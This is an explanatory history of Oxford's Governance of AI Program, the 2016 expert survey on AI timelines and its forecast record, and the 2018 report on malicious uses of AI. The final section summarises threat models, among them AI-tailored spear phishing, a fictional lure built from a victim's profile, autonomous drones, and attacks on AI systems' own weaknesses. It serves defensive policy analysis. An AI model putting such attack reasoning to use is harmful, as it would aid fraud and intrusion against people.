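# The Governance of AI Program at Oxford and Yale in 2017: Origins, People and First Work

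## What was the Governance of AI Program, and how did a Yale group and an Oxford institute form it?

The Governance of AI Program was a research program at the University of Oxford that studied AI governance, meaning the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. It was part of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded to study large-scale risks to humanity. Bostrom and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist from Yale, directed the program together. The Future of Humanity Institute (2018) announced the program in a round-up of the last three months of 2017. It said the program would do some work on AI in politics, justice, the economy and cybersecurity, but would focus mainly on advanced systems that nobody had yet built. Within a year the program had become the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).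 GovAI has since left Oxford, and FHI has closed.

FHI's reports from 2016 and 2017 suggest that Dafoe's research group at Yale and FHI's AI strategy team came together more loosely than the word "merger" implies. The word is not exactly wrong, but it suggests two separate bodies that became one on a particular day.

### FHI and "AI strategy" before 2017

FHI opened in 2005 with initial funding from James Martin, who also funded what is now the Oxford Martin School. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history, Sandberg (2024) recalls that the institute focused heavily on the ethics of human enhancement in its early years and turned towards AI from about 2011. That turn led to Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014), which began as one chapter of a planned book on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term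 potential.

Some of the AI work that followed was technical AI safety, or research on building systems that behave as intended. FHI also worked on "AI strategy", which it defined as understanding how "geopolitics, governance structures, and strategic trends" will affect the development of advanced AI (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017). According to Sandberg, the worry behind this work was that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because getting people to develop and deploy AI safely was a separate set of problems.

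The strategy work gained something of a base in 2016, when the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre started jointly with Cambridge. The Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit, funded the centre with money from Elon Musk and from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good). The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) gives the sum as £1 million. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, gives a recommended $1.5 million, presumably the same money, and lists Bostrom as the centre's director. The Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* proposed that the centre develop policies for governments and industry leaders to enact, with an explicit focus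 on the time when AI systems come to exceed human abilities in most domains. For 2016, FHI reported only one hire for the centre, Miles Brundage, as its policy research fellow.

Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest funder, noticed the gap. In *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), a write-up of a general grant, its staff praised Bostrom's originality but wrote that FHI had relatively little experience with policy analysis and advocacy, and that its junior researchers worked without much attention from a senior figure. Dafoe, an international relations scholar who had studied the causes of war and peace among great powers, could help with both.

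### The Yale group and the move to Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reported in its annual review for 2016 that Carrick Flynn and Dafoe had established the Global Politics of AI Research Group, whose mission was to help researchers and political actors adopt the best possible strategy around the development of AI. The group's eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers outnumbered FHI's staff and associates, who totaled about 24.

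Both founders already had ties to Oxford through FHI. Flynn, who had a law degree from Yale, was a research project manager on its staff. Sandberg quotes Bostrom as recalling that Flynn first came to FHI as a volunteer for "initially the lowest-level office tasks". Dafoe was an FHI research associate. In December 2016 he, Bostrom and Flynn released a working paper on policy for superintelligent AI, and he had also worked with FHI colleagues on a new survey of AI experts. The review described the Yale group in its section on FHI's own AI strategy work, between a game-theoretic model by Brundage and a draft by the philosopher Toby Ord on the atomic bomb. A reader relying only on that review would probably take the group for an FHI project.

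At the end of the review, FHI said it wanted AI strategy to be a still stronger focus in 2017, so it was recruiting a leading international relations specialist from a top US university. FHI didn't name the specialist, but it very likely had Dafoe in mind, since he fits the description closely and was working in Oxford by the end of 2017.

Dafoe does not appear among the researchers in FHI's updates for the first half of 2017. The only mention of Yale in those updates is in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017), which says that Sandberg had contributed a report on the statistics of great-power war to a workshop there. Dafoe has a long entry in the third-quarter update. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017) listed him as assistant professor at Yale, lead of the Global Politics of AI Research Group and research associate at FHI, and said he had taken a year's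 sabbatical to work with the group in Oxford. He and Flynn were organising FHI's strategy team. He was also drafting a research agenda that was not yet public, analysing openness and global cooperation in AI, and "developing the relationship with the University of Oxford". That phrase may refer to plans for a more formal arrangement, though FHI did not say so.

The program was then announced in the last quarter of the year. In December, Dafoe gave a talk on AI governance at a workshop on machine learning and computer security, part of the machine learning conference then known as NIPS. The slides listed Dafoe's affiliation as "Yale / FHI, Oxford".

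### Who did the work

The people around the program in 2017 had different ties to the university. Three of them, Bostrom, Brundage and Flynn, were clearly FHI employees. Brundage ran the policy side. He co-chaired a workshop on the misuse of AI in February, began a paper on verifiable and enforceable agreements in AI safety, wrote a career guide for newcomers, and in September spoke to a cross-party group of British parliamentarians interested in AI. Flynn did much of the organising. He also researched surveillance, the coordination of international research, and the difference between a world with one dominant power and a world with several. In the spring he had begun work on combining AI with encryption to detect crime.

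Ben Garfinkel's position is less clear. FHI listed him among its researchers in the third quarter, working on case studies and questions of international governance relevant to advanced AI, and also on the political significance of blockchain technology. But *AI*, a case study that the University of Oxford wrote for the 2021 national assessment of British research, gives 8 October 2018 as the start of his employment and 4 September 2018 as the start of Dafoe's. The same list gives October 2012 for Bostrom, who had run FHI since 2005, and August 2015 for Stuart Armstrong, a safety researcher who joined in 2011 according to Sandberg. Some of the dates must therefore mark a later contract, and Garfinkel may well have had an earlier one. Dafoe's date is easier to believe, because FHI described him in 2017 as a Yale professor on leave.

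The others were students, interns or visitors:

- Jade Leung had just joined the team as a doctoral student in international relations at Oxford. She was reading her way through the literature on emerging technologies and international cooperation, with a view to designing a global regime for long-term AI.
- Baobao Zhang was a doctoral candidate at Yale and a junior visiting scholar at Nuffield College, which is part of Oxford but not of FHI. She ran surveys of what the public thought about the risks and regulation of AI.
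- Tamay Besiroglu came as an intern. He used game theory to model AI races, in which competition tempts developers to trade safety for speed, and looked for interventions that might make such races less dangerous.
- Clare Lyle, an intern from the second quarter, helped Brundage with the report on the misuse workshop.

Roxanne Heston appears with the team in a program photograph that Sandberg reprints, but she has no entry in FHI's four quarterly updates for 2017, so her role at the time is unclear. The photograph also shows Tanya Singh and Laura Pomarius, who had joined FHI that spring, Singh as a temporary administrator and Pomarius as a web officer.

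### Evidence for the House of Lords

One of the team's first joint products was a submission to Parliament. The House of Lords had appointed a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 29 June 2017 to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. The committee's *Call for evidence* (2017) asked for written submissions of no more than six pages by 6 September. Dafoe, a Yale professor on leave, and Brundage, an Oxford research fellow, wrote FHI's submission some months before the program had a name.

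Bostrom gave evidence in person on 10 October. The committee published some 200 items of evidence the next day, according to AI Business' *UK House of Lords AI Committee Releases Massive Bank of Statements* (2017). The Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank, later remarked that FHI's written evidence was explicit about long-term safety concerns and included an offer to support policy thinking on them, whereas Bostrom did not go into the risks as a witness.

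The University of Oxford implied in its case study that FHI's evidence influenced the committee. It cited two recommendations, one for more funded doctoral places in AI and one that funders should insist that applicants show awareness of how others might misuse their research. The second is close to FHI's concerns. But the university wrote the case study to demonstrate its own influence, and it said only that the recommendations came "following" FHI's evidence. Since the committee had some 200 items before it, that is weak support for a causal claim.

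### The money

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, paid for most of this. The grants that bear on the program are these:

| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | FHI, general support | £1,620,452 |
| July 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Yale, for Dafoe's research | $299,320 |
| Probably 2018 | Open Philanthropy | Oxford, for Dafoe's research | £323,646 |
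| July 2018 | Open Philanthropy | FHI, several programs | up to £13,428,434 |
| 2018 | Future of Life Institute | Governance of AI Program | $276,000 |
| 2018 | Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund | Joint grant with Zhang | $250,000 |

The grant list of Good Ventures, the foundation that finances Open Philanthropy's giving, includes a July 2017 gift to Yale (*Yale University*), made shortly before Dafoe's time in Oxford began. According to Open Philanthropy, the money was for two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences, as well as Dafoe's salary, relocation and health insurance for his work in Oxford. Yale therefore received money so that one of its professors could spend part of the year building up a team at another university.

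The March grant was larger but less specific. FHI planned to put £1 million of it into reserves, which then stood at about £327,000, and to spend the rest on junior staff. FHI's update gave the sum as "roughly £1.7m", while Sandberg gives £1.6 million. Open Philanthropy's exact figure should settle the matter, though FHI's higher number may include an earlier grant for a biosecurity specialist, which the funder treated as part of the same package. The March 2017 write-up does not mention a governance program. Open Philanthropy later stated in *Future of Humanity Institute*, the entry for its 2018 awards, that its earlier grants to FHI had "helped fund part of the Governance of AI program", but it did not say how large a part.

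The 2018 awards were much larger than the rest, but they ran over three years and covered biosecurity and other work as well as AI. The largest parts were for a training program under the FHI researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, for biosecurity staff and for the Governance of AI Program, and some of the total depended on successful hiring. Sandberg adds that a large share stayed unspent because Oxford's philosophy faculty, to which FHI belonged, had little capacity to hire and later froze hiring. The commonly cited figure of £13.3 million differs slightly from the one in the table, probably because Open Philanthropy revised the amounts five times up to January 2021.

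The smaller gift to Oxford continued the funding that had gone to Yale. Open Philanthropy's description of it mentions the time "while Professor Dafoe was at Yale", so it was made after he moved, most likely in 2018. The Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme* (2023), a late web entry for the 2018 grant, still lists Dafoe at Yale. That grant was to study Chinese AI research and policy thought, relations between governments and AI firms, ways to verify agreements on AI, and the properties of AI systems that might guide how states govern them.

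### Was it a merger?

A merger would require two organisations with separate staff or budgets, and some act that joined them. There is some case for two organisations, since the Yale group had its own name, members and volunteers, and from July 2017 there was money at Yale for its leader's research. But there is no evidence of an act that joined them. FHI announced the "formation" of a program without mentioning the Yale group, and its updates do not report a transfer of members, an agreement between the universities or a closing date for the group. An older GovAI history page describes the centre as "succeeding" both groups, which is a better word than "merger" because one body can succeed another without a formal act.

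The overlap of people also counts against the stronger term. When Flynn and Dafoe set up the Yale group, Flynn worked for FHI and Dafoe was already an FHI associate. By the autumn of 2017 they were running FHI's strategy team. The simplest reading is that FHI gave a name and a second director to an existing team, and that the Yale group's work continued within it. It is not known how many of the eleven members and thirty-odd volunteers joined that team. Of the team members FHI described in 2017, only Zhang and Dafoe had a current post or place at Yale.

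The lack of a founding act also explains why sources give three different dates for GovAI's founding. GovAI now says that it began at Yale in 2016, with Dafoe as founding director, and became an academic centre at Oxford in 2018. Sandberg puts the launch in 2017 and says that Dafoe joined FHI that year to establish the program. He doesn't mention the Yale group or that Dafoe was an FHI associate in 2016. The University of Oxford's case study says the centre was "established in 2018", the year it took its new name and Dafoe was appointed at Oxford. All three dates are defensible, since the research group started in 2016, the program was announced in 2017, and the centre was named in 2018. The right date for the program itself is late 2017, when FHI published the announcement with its new year's greetings for 2018.

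### What became of GovAI and FHI

The group changed its name in 2018 partly as a way of "signalling our growth", according to its annual report (GovAI 2018). Its core team then had five full-time researchers. It became FHI's largest team and left the university in 2021 to escape what Sandberg calls the bureaucratic restrictions of the philosophy faculty. Garfinkel took over as director of the new non-profit, which now has offices in Washington and London. FHI remained under the faculty, which froze its hiring and fundraising from 2020 and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

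## What did the 2017 survey of AI researchers ask, and how have its forecasts held up?

The first well-known work by members of the group was a survey that predated the program. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported when machine learning researchers expected AI to outperform people at various kinds of work. The researchers responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016, about eighteen months before FHI announced the program.

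According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Katja Grace and John Salvatier ran the survey in collaboration with Dafoe, Zhang and Owain Evans. Grace leads AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Evans was at FHI, and Grace and Dafoe also listed it as an affiliation. FHI, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy supported the work, and the authors thanked Bostrom for inspiring it. Yale's role is less clear. Dafoe and Zhang belonged to its political science department, and the consent text in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* gave Yale as the contact for questions about participants' rights, so the ethical review probably took place there.

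### The questions and the curves

Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), two of the field's leading conferences, and 352 of them (21%) replied. They offered payment for completing the questionnaire, which took about 12 minutes, and gave each person a random subset of the questions.

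The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to think about feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore tasks such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage. Earlier surveys had used less demanding definitions. Vincent Müller and Bostrom, for example, had asked about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person.

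Half of the respondents received a "fixed-probability" version of each forecasting question, which asked how many years until the chance of an event reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half received a "fixed-years" version, which asked how likely the event was within three given periods. The paper gives those periods as 10, 25 and 50 years, but the 25 seems to be a slip, because AI Impacts gives 20. AI Impacts also reports that a typo changed the 50 to 40 for HLMI.

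Either version yields three points on a curve showing how an event's probability grows with time. To fill in the rest, Grace and colleagues used least squares to fit a gamma distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters (shape and scale), to each person's three points. For someone who gave the median answers to the fixed-probability question about HLMI (15, 40 and 100 years), a gamma curve with a shape of 2 and a scale of 24 years comes close, with a probability of 13% at 15 years, 50% at 40 and 92% at 100. The group forecast for any year t is the average of the individual curves at that year, (F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n, and the headline date is the year in which that average reaches 50%.

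Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve several judgements. When curves are averaged, a minority who expect HLMI very soon can determine the early part of the group's curve almost by themselves. The group's 10% date was 9 years away, although the median answer to the direct question was 15 years. A gamma curve also rises towards 100% over time, so it cannot represent the view that HLMI may never come.

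### What the researchers expected

As a group, the respondents put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 45 years, or by 2061. They expected AI to reach 20 of 32 narrower milestones within ten years. For example, they gave AI a 50% chance of translating languages by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026, driving trucks by 2027, doing retail sales by 2031, writing a bestselling book by 2049 and performing surgery by 2053.

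Individual forecasts varied enormously. Neither seniority nor citations predicted a person's HLMI date, but the region where they took their first degree did. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance within 30 years, against 74 years for those who had studied in North America. Grace and colleagues did not explain the difference. AI Impacts adds that more than half of respondents guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher about the date, though the forecasts varied too much for all of them to be right.

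The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)". That category includes outcomes other than extinction, so the figure is not quite a 5% chance of extinction. The medians for the five possible outcomes add up to only 80%, which can happen because each median is taken separately. In the AI Impacts write-up, the author found it notable that scientists would give such odds to their own project, but conceded that the figure might come from "misuse of small probabilities".

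AI Impacts was generous in reporting broad support among researchers for the arguments behind AI safety. Seventy percent agreed that an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought work on it was less valuable at the time than work on other problems in the field. On safety research in general, 48% wanted society to give it more priority and 12% wanted less.

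AI Impacts knew of at least 20 media outlets, blogs and industry sites that had discussed the survey, most of them to summarise its findings (*Walsh 2017 Survey*, an archived copy of AI Impacts' pages). The blogger Scott Alexander thought the survey's sample was a good cross-section of mainstream opinion and an improvement on Müller and Bostrom's (review reposted in Slate Star Codex Abridged, 2017). The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* later published the paper by Grace and colleagues as a "Viewpoint".

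### All tasks or all jobs

A smaller group of respondents instead estimated when "full automation of labour" would be possible, meaning that for any occupation, machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 122 years, 77 years later than the forecast for HLMI.

On a natural reading, the two answers are in the wrong order. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, and for any given year its probability should be at least as high. The median answers, as AI Impacts gives them, show the reverse in both versions of the question:

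| | Years until 10% | Years until 50% | Years until 90% | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 15 | 40 | 100 | 1% | 10% | 30% (within 40) |
| Full automation | 50 | 90 | 200 | 0% | 0.01% | 3% |

At 20 years, the medians differ by a factor of a thousand. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual respondent was necessarily inconsistent. But respondents got one question or the other at random, so the two groups should have held much the same beliefs on average, and the wording must account for most of the difference.

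How it did so is less certain. People who got the jobs question first had to estimate when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, and then name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Their medians for that last job were 50, 100 and 200 years, almost the same as for full automation. They seem to have thought of the hardest case and reused its date. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) offered other possible explanations in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports a later round of the survey. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and some respondents may have thought that automating a job included physical work or required employers to adopt the machines.

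It is unclear which date is better, since thinking through particular jobs might correct a hasty answer or might make respondents focus too much on one awkward example. But 2061 can't be treated as the profession's considered belief about when machines will surpass people, because a nearly equivalent question produced 2138. Answers also depended on whether the question fixed the year or the probability. The median respondent said HLMI would have an even chance of arriving within 40 years, but gave it only a 30% chance when asked how likely it was within that same period. Grace and colleagues knew of no good evidence about which version was more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

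### Were these the right people to ask?

Nearly four in five of the researchers invited did not reply, and those with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to respond. To reduce this risk, Grace and colleagues kept the survey short and left its subject out of the invitation. They also compared respondents with a random sample of 399 people who had not answered, and called the differences small, which somewhat understates them. Respondents had on average 2,741 citations and 8.6 years in the field, against 4,528 citations and 11.1 years for non-respondents. Women made up 5% of respondents and 10% of non-respondents. Still, citations and seniority did not predict HLMI dates. Region did, but it was similar in the two groups. Any serious bias would have to come from something they did not measure, such as prior interest in the subject.

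Grace has since defended the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, comparing the 15% response rate of the 2023 round with the 4% of a larger survey by other researchers. In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the 2023 results, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups had responded at similar rates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) repeats a different worry, that people who choose to work in AI may be too optimistic about it. The survey itself could not rule this out.

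For the wider field, Grace and colleagues cited a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh with a question "almost identical to ours". Its median dates were 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists, close to the 2057 that their own respondents gave in the fixed-probability version. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), however, Walsh asked when a computer could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Grace and colleagues had deliberately set a higher standard. The similar dates are therefore weaker evidence that the two groups agreed, since either Walsh's experts were more cautious or neither group paid much attention to the definition.

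A more basic objection is that being able to build AI systems doesn't make someone good at predicting their progress. The authors raised it themselves, citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that political experts predicted less accurately than crude extrapolation. They replied that progress in many technologies is fairly regular over long periods, even when single breakthroughs are not, and that an average of many forecasts usually beats a randomly chosen one. They also noted that many of the milestones were forecast to happen within a decade, so others could check the predictions.

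Recent evidence gives some reason to trust AI researchers' forecasts over those of trained forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. AI experts underestimated it, but by less than the general public and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions. This ranking may not last. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that began in April 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to succeed 80% of the time on software tasks of eight hours or more by 2028, and the median expert by 2030.

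### The later rounds

Zhang and Dafoe took part in a follow-up survey in late 2019, by which time the program had become GovAI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) used 296 responses from researchers who had published at the 2018 conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This definition was looser than the one in the 2016 survey. The paper also combined the forecasts differently, by taking the median of the fitted parameters. Applied to the 2016 survey, this method gives a 50% date of 2058.

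Zhang and colleagues also surveyed the 2016 respondents again, using the original definition, and matched the answers of 49 of them. Their combined forecast for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. The shift was not statistically significant with so few people, but it gives no sign that researchers came to expect HLMI sooner between 2016 and 2019. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome in the 2019 survey was 2%.

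AI Impacts returned to its own wording for the next rounds:

| Year of survey | Responses | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 (looser definition) | 296 | 2060 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gave an HLMI date of 2059, later corrected to 2060, and the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was again 5%. In the next survey, after a year that included the launch of GPT-4, the HLMI date was thirteen years earlier. Researchers had probably changed their views. Grace and colleagues had widened the sample from two publication venues to six, but found that this had little effect on the answers. Even the fixed-years version of the question, which always produces later dates, now gave 34 years, compared with 37 for the two versions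 combined in 2022. The gap between respondents educated in Asia and everyone else had also narrowed, to 11 years.

In the full automation column, the date moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, while the HLMI date hardly moved. It is hard to think of a belief about AI that would justify both, which is a reason not to read too much into small movements in the forecasts.

A further round in December 2024 drew 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts reported the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The respondents' forecast for mathematics seems to have been too late. According to Todd, their median date for AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several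 years.

### The task forecasts against events

Half of all events should happen before their median forecast dates, some of them much earlier, so a very early event does not by itself show that the forecasters were bad. A fairer test is calibration, which means that about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance should happen, and likewise for other probabilities.

Patrick Levermore (2023) of the research group Rethink Priorities applied such a test to the 32 milestones. For each he took the median fixed-probability answers, rounded down to the nearest stated probability, and judged whether AI had publicly reached the milestone by February 2023. Sorted by the chance that the experts had given, his verdicts come out as follows:

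| Chance given by the experts | Milestones | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

The experts expected about nine successes and Levermore counted ten, which is good calibration for so small a set. Their Brier score, the average squared distance between forecast and outcome, was 0.21, where zero is perfect and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The score would have been worse if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner or later. The forecasts were less impressive at predicting which milestones would come first. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 would happen, and gave each the same 31% chance, would also have scored about 0.21, although Levermore's rounding counted against the experts. According to Levermore, AI had moved faster than they expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.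 Laundry folding, with a median forecast of five and a half years, was one of the late milestones.

Since then, the language tasks have gone roughly to schedule. The translation milestone required AI to match a fluent bilingual with no training as a translator, for most kinds of text and most popular languages. Levermore judged in February 2023 that AI had not yet done so. Current models very probably can, so the experts' forecast of 2024 looks about right. The essay milestone required a history essay that would earn high grades and get past plagiarism detectors. He judged that AI had not met this either, but chatbots almost certainly have by now, at or somewhat before the expected 2026. Truck driving is forecast for 2027, and that milestone covers the whole occupation, so driverless lorries on a few motorway routes would not meet it.

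The median forecasts for mathematics were badly wrong. Respondents expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a difficult contest for university students, in about 34 years, or 2050. They expected it to routinely and autonomously prove theorems fit for top journals in 43 years, or 2059. By 2025 a Google DeepMind system had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the equivalent contest for school students, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Todd reports that by September 2026 AI scored 94% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers, and that by October it had solved hundreds of further open problems. AI can therefore very likely match the best Putnam entrants. Whether it has met the journal milestone is still arguable, because it must also come up with the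 theorems, and people posed most of the famous open problems. The median forecast for proving such theorems was more than thirty years too late.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised the 2016 respondents, but it doesn't show that they were careless about probability. The median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of proving publishable theorems by 2026. An event with a chance of about one in ten therefore happened, as such events regularly do for well-calibrated forecasters. The Putnam forecast looks worse, because the median respondent didn't put the chance at 10% until 2031. But the two results are hardly separate evidence, since whatever made AI good at one kind of mathematics also made it good at the other.

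The 2024 respondents have less excuse, because they had seen eight more years of progress. Their median forecast for a famous open problem looked some 28 years too late less than two years after they gave it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025, one quarter of the experts on a different panel were also cautious, putting the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at only 30%, while another quarter put it at 81%. Todd's own estimate was 7% by the end of 2027.

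The HLMI forecast cannot be scored yet. HLMI had not arrived by 2025, but the group had given it only a 10% chance of doing so. A harder test may come from their forecast for the job they knew best, AI researcher. Their median date for its automation was 50 years away, with a 10% chance after 25 years, in 2041. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect that in 2027 an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. That forecast may be wrong, but if it is right, the respondents will have been poorly calibrated about their own job, because those who got the fixed-years version gave a median chance of 1% even by 2036.

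## How did a February 2017 workshop lead to the report on malicious uses of AI?

In February 2017, about three dozen people met in Oxford for two days to discuss how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. A year later 26 authors, including several members of FHI's strategy team, published a 100-page report on the subject, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018).

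### From workshop to report

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) organised the workshop with two Cambridge centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Brundage chaired it with Shahar Avin of CSER. By the end of 2016, FHI had confirmed participants from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The published list of participants has 36 names. It is probably incomplete, because it omits the FHI researcher Sebastian Farquhar, who took part according to FHI.

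The first day opened with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, after which the participants split into groups to think up attacks and then defences. On the second day a smaller group agreed that someone should produce a research agenda, and voted on which defences seemed useful and tractable. This helps to explain why the finished report has far more open questions than firm proposals. The workshop ran under the Chatham House Rule, which let participants use what they heard but not reveal who said it, so outsiders cannot trace ideas to individual participants.

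Brundage, Avin and others then wrote a draft and sent it to all the attendees and other specialists. *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2018) describes "almost a year of sustained work" with the company's partners. Ten of the eventual authors are not on the participant list. Two of them, Bobby Filar and Hyrum Anderson of the security company Endgame, had done some of the research on evading malware detectors that the report cites.

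### Whose report was it?

In its annual report for 2018, GovAI described the work as "incubated and largely prepared by GovAI/FHI". "Incubated" is fair, because FHI hosted the workshop and employed the lead author. "Largely prepared" is harder to reconcile with the list of authors. Seven of the 26 gave FHI as their affiliation, while four gave CSER, three OpenAI, two Endgame and two the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The other eight came from eight different places, including Stanford, the EFF and Open Philanthropy. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, counted 14 institutions in all.

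The authors are listed in order of contribution. Brundage comes first, but the next four are Avin, Jack Clark of OpenAI, Helen Toner of Open Philanthropy and Peter Eckersley of the EFF, followed by Garfinkel and Dafoe. The order doesn't show how much each person did, and Brundage may have written much of the text. Still, when the report came out, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) described it only as "involving several of our researchers", which fits the author list better than GovAI's later wording. FHI led the work and supplied the largest group of authors, but Avin shared the drafting and most of the authors worked elsewhere.

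### Why AI should help attackers

Brundage and colleagues considered only deliberate harm, and only technology that existed or was plausible within five years. They left out accidents, unemployment and races between developers. Their argument starts from the observation that AI is "dual-use": the same system can serve good or bad ends, just as human intelligence can. A program that searches software for flaws, for example, is useful both to the people who repair the flaws and to the people who exploit them. Other properties of AI then affect attacks in different ways:

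| Property of AI | Expected effect on attacks |
|---|---|
| It is efficient and scalable: cheaper or faster than a person, and easy to copy | More attacks, on more targets |
| It spreads quickly, because researchers publish methods and code | More people able to attack |
| It puts distance between attacker and victim | More people willing to attack, and more attacks that are hard to trace |
| It can exceed human abilities | New attacks, such as convincing imitations of a voice |
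| It has unsolved weaknesses of its own | New attacks on the AI systems that other people rely on |

The authors inferred from these properties that existing threats would expand, new ones would appear, and the typical attack would become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to attribute and more likely to exploit a weakness in an AI system.

The claim about targeting is the most interesting, because attackers had until then faced a trade-off between reach and success rate. Ordinary phishing sends the same message to huge numbers of people and rarely works. Spear phishing, which tailors the message to one person, works better but takes skilled labour. An attack is profitable when the chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost. Suppose a tailored message costs $50 to prepare and succeeds one time in twenty. The attack is then profitable only against victims who would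 yield more than $1,000. If software cuts the cost to 50 cents, the threshold falls to $10, and nearly everyone becomes a possible target.

In one of the report's fictional scenarios, an administrator looks after a security robot that its manufacturer guarantees to be unhackable. An AI system works out from her online profile that she likes model trains and suggests a suitable lure, and a hired freelancer builds the malicious file. She opens what looks like a shop's brochure, and the attackers obtain her password for the robot, which makes the manufacturer's guarantee irrelevant. The AI only researches the victim, which used to be the expensive part, and never attacks the robot itself.

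### Three kinds of security

The authors applied the argument to digital, physical and political security. They knew of no publicly documented digital attack that used AI, and relied on demonstrations by security researchers. The company ZeroFox, for instance, had built a system that wrote tweets to suit each recipient's interests and got many of them to click on a link. In a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within a year, but people in the security business have some interest in expecting new threats. The report's other evidence on automated hacking was weaker. The program that won a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, had done badly against human experts.

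The main worry in the physical domain was drones. Groups such as Islamic State were already using drones with human pilots, and autonomy would let one person control many. Brundage and colleagues expected attackers to gain an advantage for some time, because drones were cheap and only places like airports could afford defences against them. Regulators had an obvious place to start, because a single company, DJI, had about 70% of the consumer drone market, while no company held a similar position in AI software.

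The political threats were propaganda, fabricated video and surveillance. The report noted that once convincing fakes are common, people can also dismiss genuine recordings as fake. On surveillance, it argued that authoritarian governments already collected more data than they had the resources to analyse, and that AI would remove this limit. The report suggested several ways to protect public debate in democracies, but judged that stopping authoritarian states from making full use of AI would be even harder.

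*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* left open whether attackers or defenders would win in the long run. It predicted that defences would succeed where the solution was visible, needed little new coordination and suited the interests of those who had to pay for it. It also predicted that protecting people from manipulation would be much harder than protecting computers from hackers.

### What the authors recommended

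The four main recommendations were mild:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers.
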